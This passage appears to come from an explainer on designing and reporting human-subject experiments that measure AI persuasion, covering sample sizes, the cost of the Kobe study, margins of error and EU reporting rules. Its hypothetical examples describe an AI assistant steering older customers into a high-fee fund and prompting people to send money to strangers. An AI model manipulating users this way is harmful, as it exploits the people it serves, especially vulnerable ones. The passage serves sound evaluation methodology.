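The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that a true effect of this size would produce a significant result four times out of five. The 0.5 × 0.5 measures how much yes-or-no answers vary when half of them are yes, and the 2 accounts for chance error in both arms. An experiment with one arm that talks to the AI and one control arm needs 784 people.

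Comparing the effects on two groups takes many more. If the AI moves young people by 10 points and older people by 20, the difference of 10 points depends on four percentages, each with its own chance error. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² = 784

There are now four arms, so the total is 3,136.

| Question | Arms | People per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
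| Does the AI move one group by 10 points? | 2 | 392 | 784 |
| Does its effect differ by 10 points between young and old? | 4 | 784 | 3,136 |
| Does that age difference itself vary by 10 points with AI experience? | 8 | 1,568 | 12,544 |

The four-group design splits 3,136 people into groups of 784, each large enough to detect a 10-point effect within that group. The comparisons between young and old and between low and high experience each use all 3,136 people. But reliably showing whether experience matters more for older people than for younger ones would take four times as many participants.

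The Kobe experiment had 130 participants. Tamura and colleagues estimated that it could reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 3.45 or more, such as a difference between 50% and 78%. They paid older participants 10,000 yen each, including travel. At that rate, paying the 1,568 older people in the larger design would cost about 15.7 million yen, or roughly $105,000 at 150 yen to the dollar, before staff and recruitment costs. That is a lot for a university department but very little for a company that trains frontier models.

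Assuming that about half the participants say yes is cautious for an effect of a fixed size, because answers vary most at 50%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 390 people in total. But serious harms are usually rare, and changes in their rates are usually small. If the AI raised the share of people who send money to a stranger from 2% to 4%, the number of victims would double, yet detecting this would take about 2,270 people in one group alone. The formula also assumes equal-sized arms and no dropouts.

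### What to report

A developer should state who took part, including their ages and how often they use AI, because "adults in the United States" is too vague. It should also state how it recruited them, including whether they came from a crowd-working platform, a customer list or a population register, and how many people declined or dropped out.

The developer should report the effect for each group with a margin of error, including groups where the effect wasn't statistically significant. With 784 people in a group, the margin is about 7 points either way, so an estimate of 4 points would be compatible with no effect or with an effect of 11 points. The developer should choose the groups before seeing the results. If it compares ten unrelated groupings and none of them matters, at least one will still look significant about 40% of the time.

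Finally, the developer should name the users to whom the result doesn't apply. For the bank's assistant, a useful summary might read:

> Among customers aged 65 and over, the assistant raised the share who chose the high-fee fund by 14 points (95% interval: 7 to 21). We recruited 784 of them by letter from our customer list, and 31% of those invited took part. Nobody in the test had a dementia diagnosis or had used the assistant for more than a month. Participants invested $5 of our money, so the result may not hold for larger sums.

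The EU code doesn't guarantee that the public will see this much detail. Signatories publish a summary of their model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary only has to include a high-level description of the results. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a full breakdown by age but publish only a single average.
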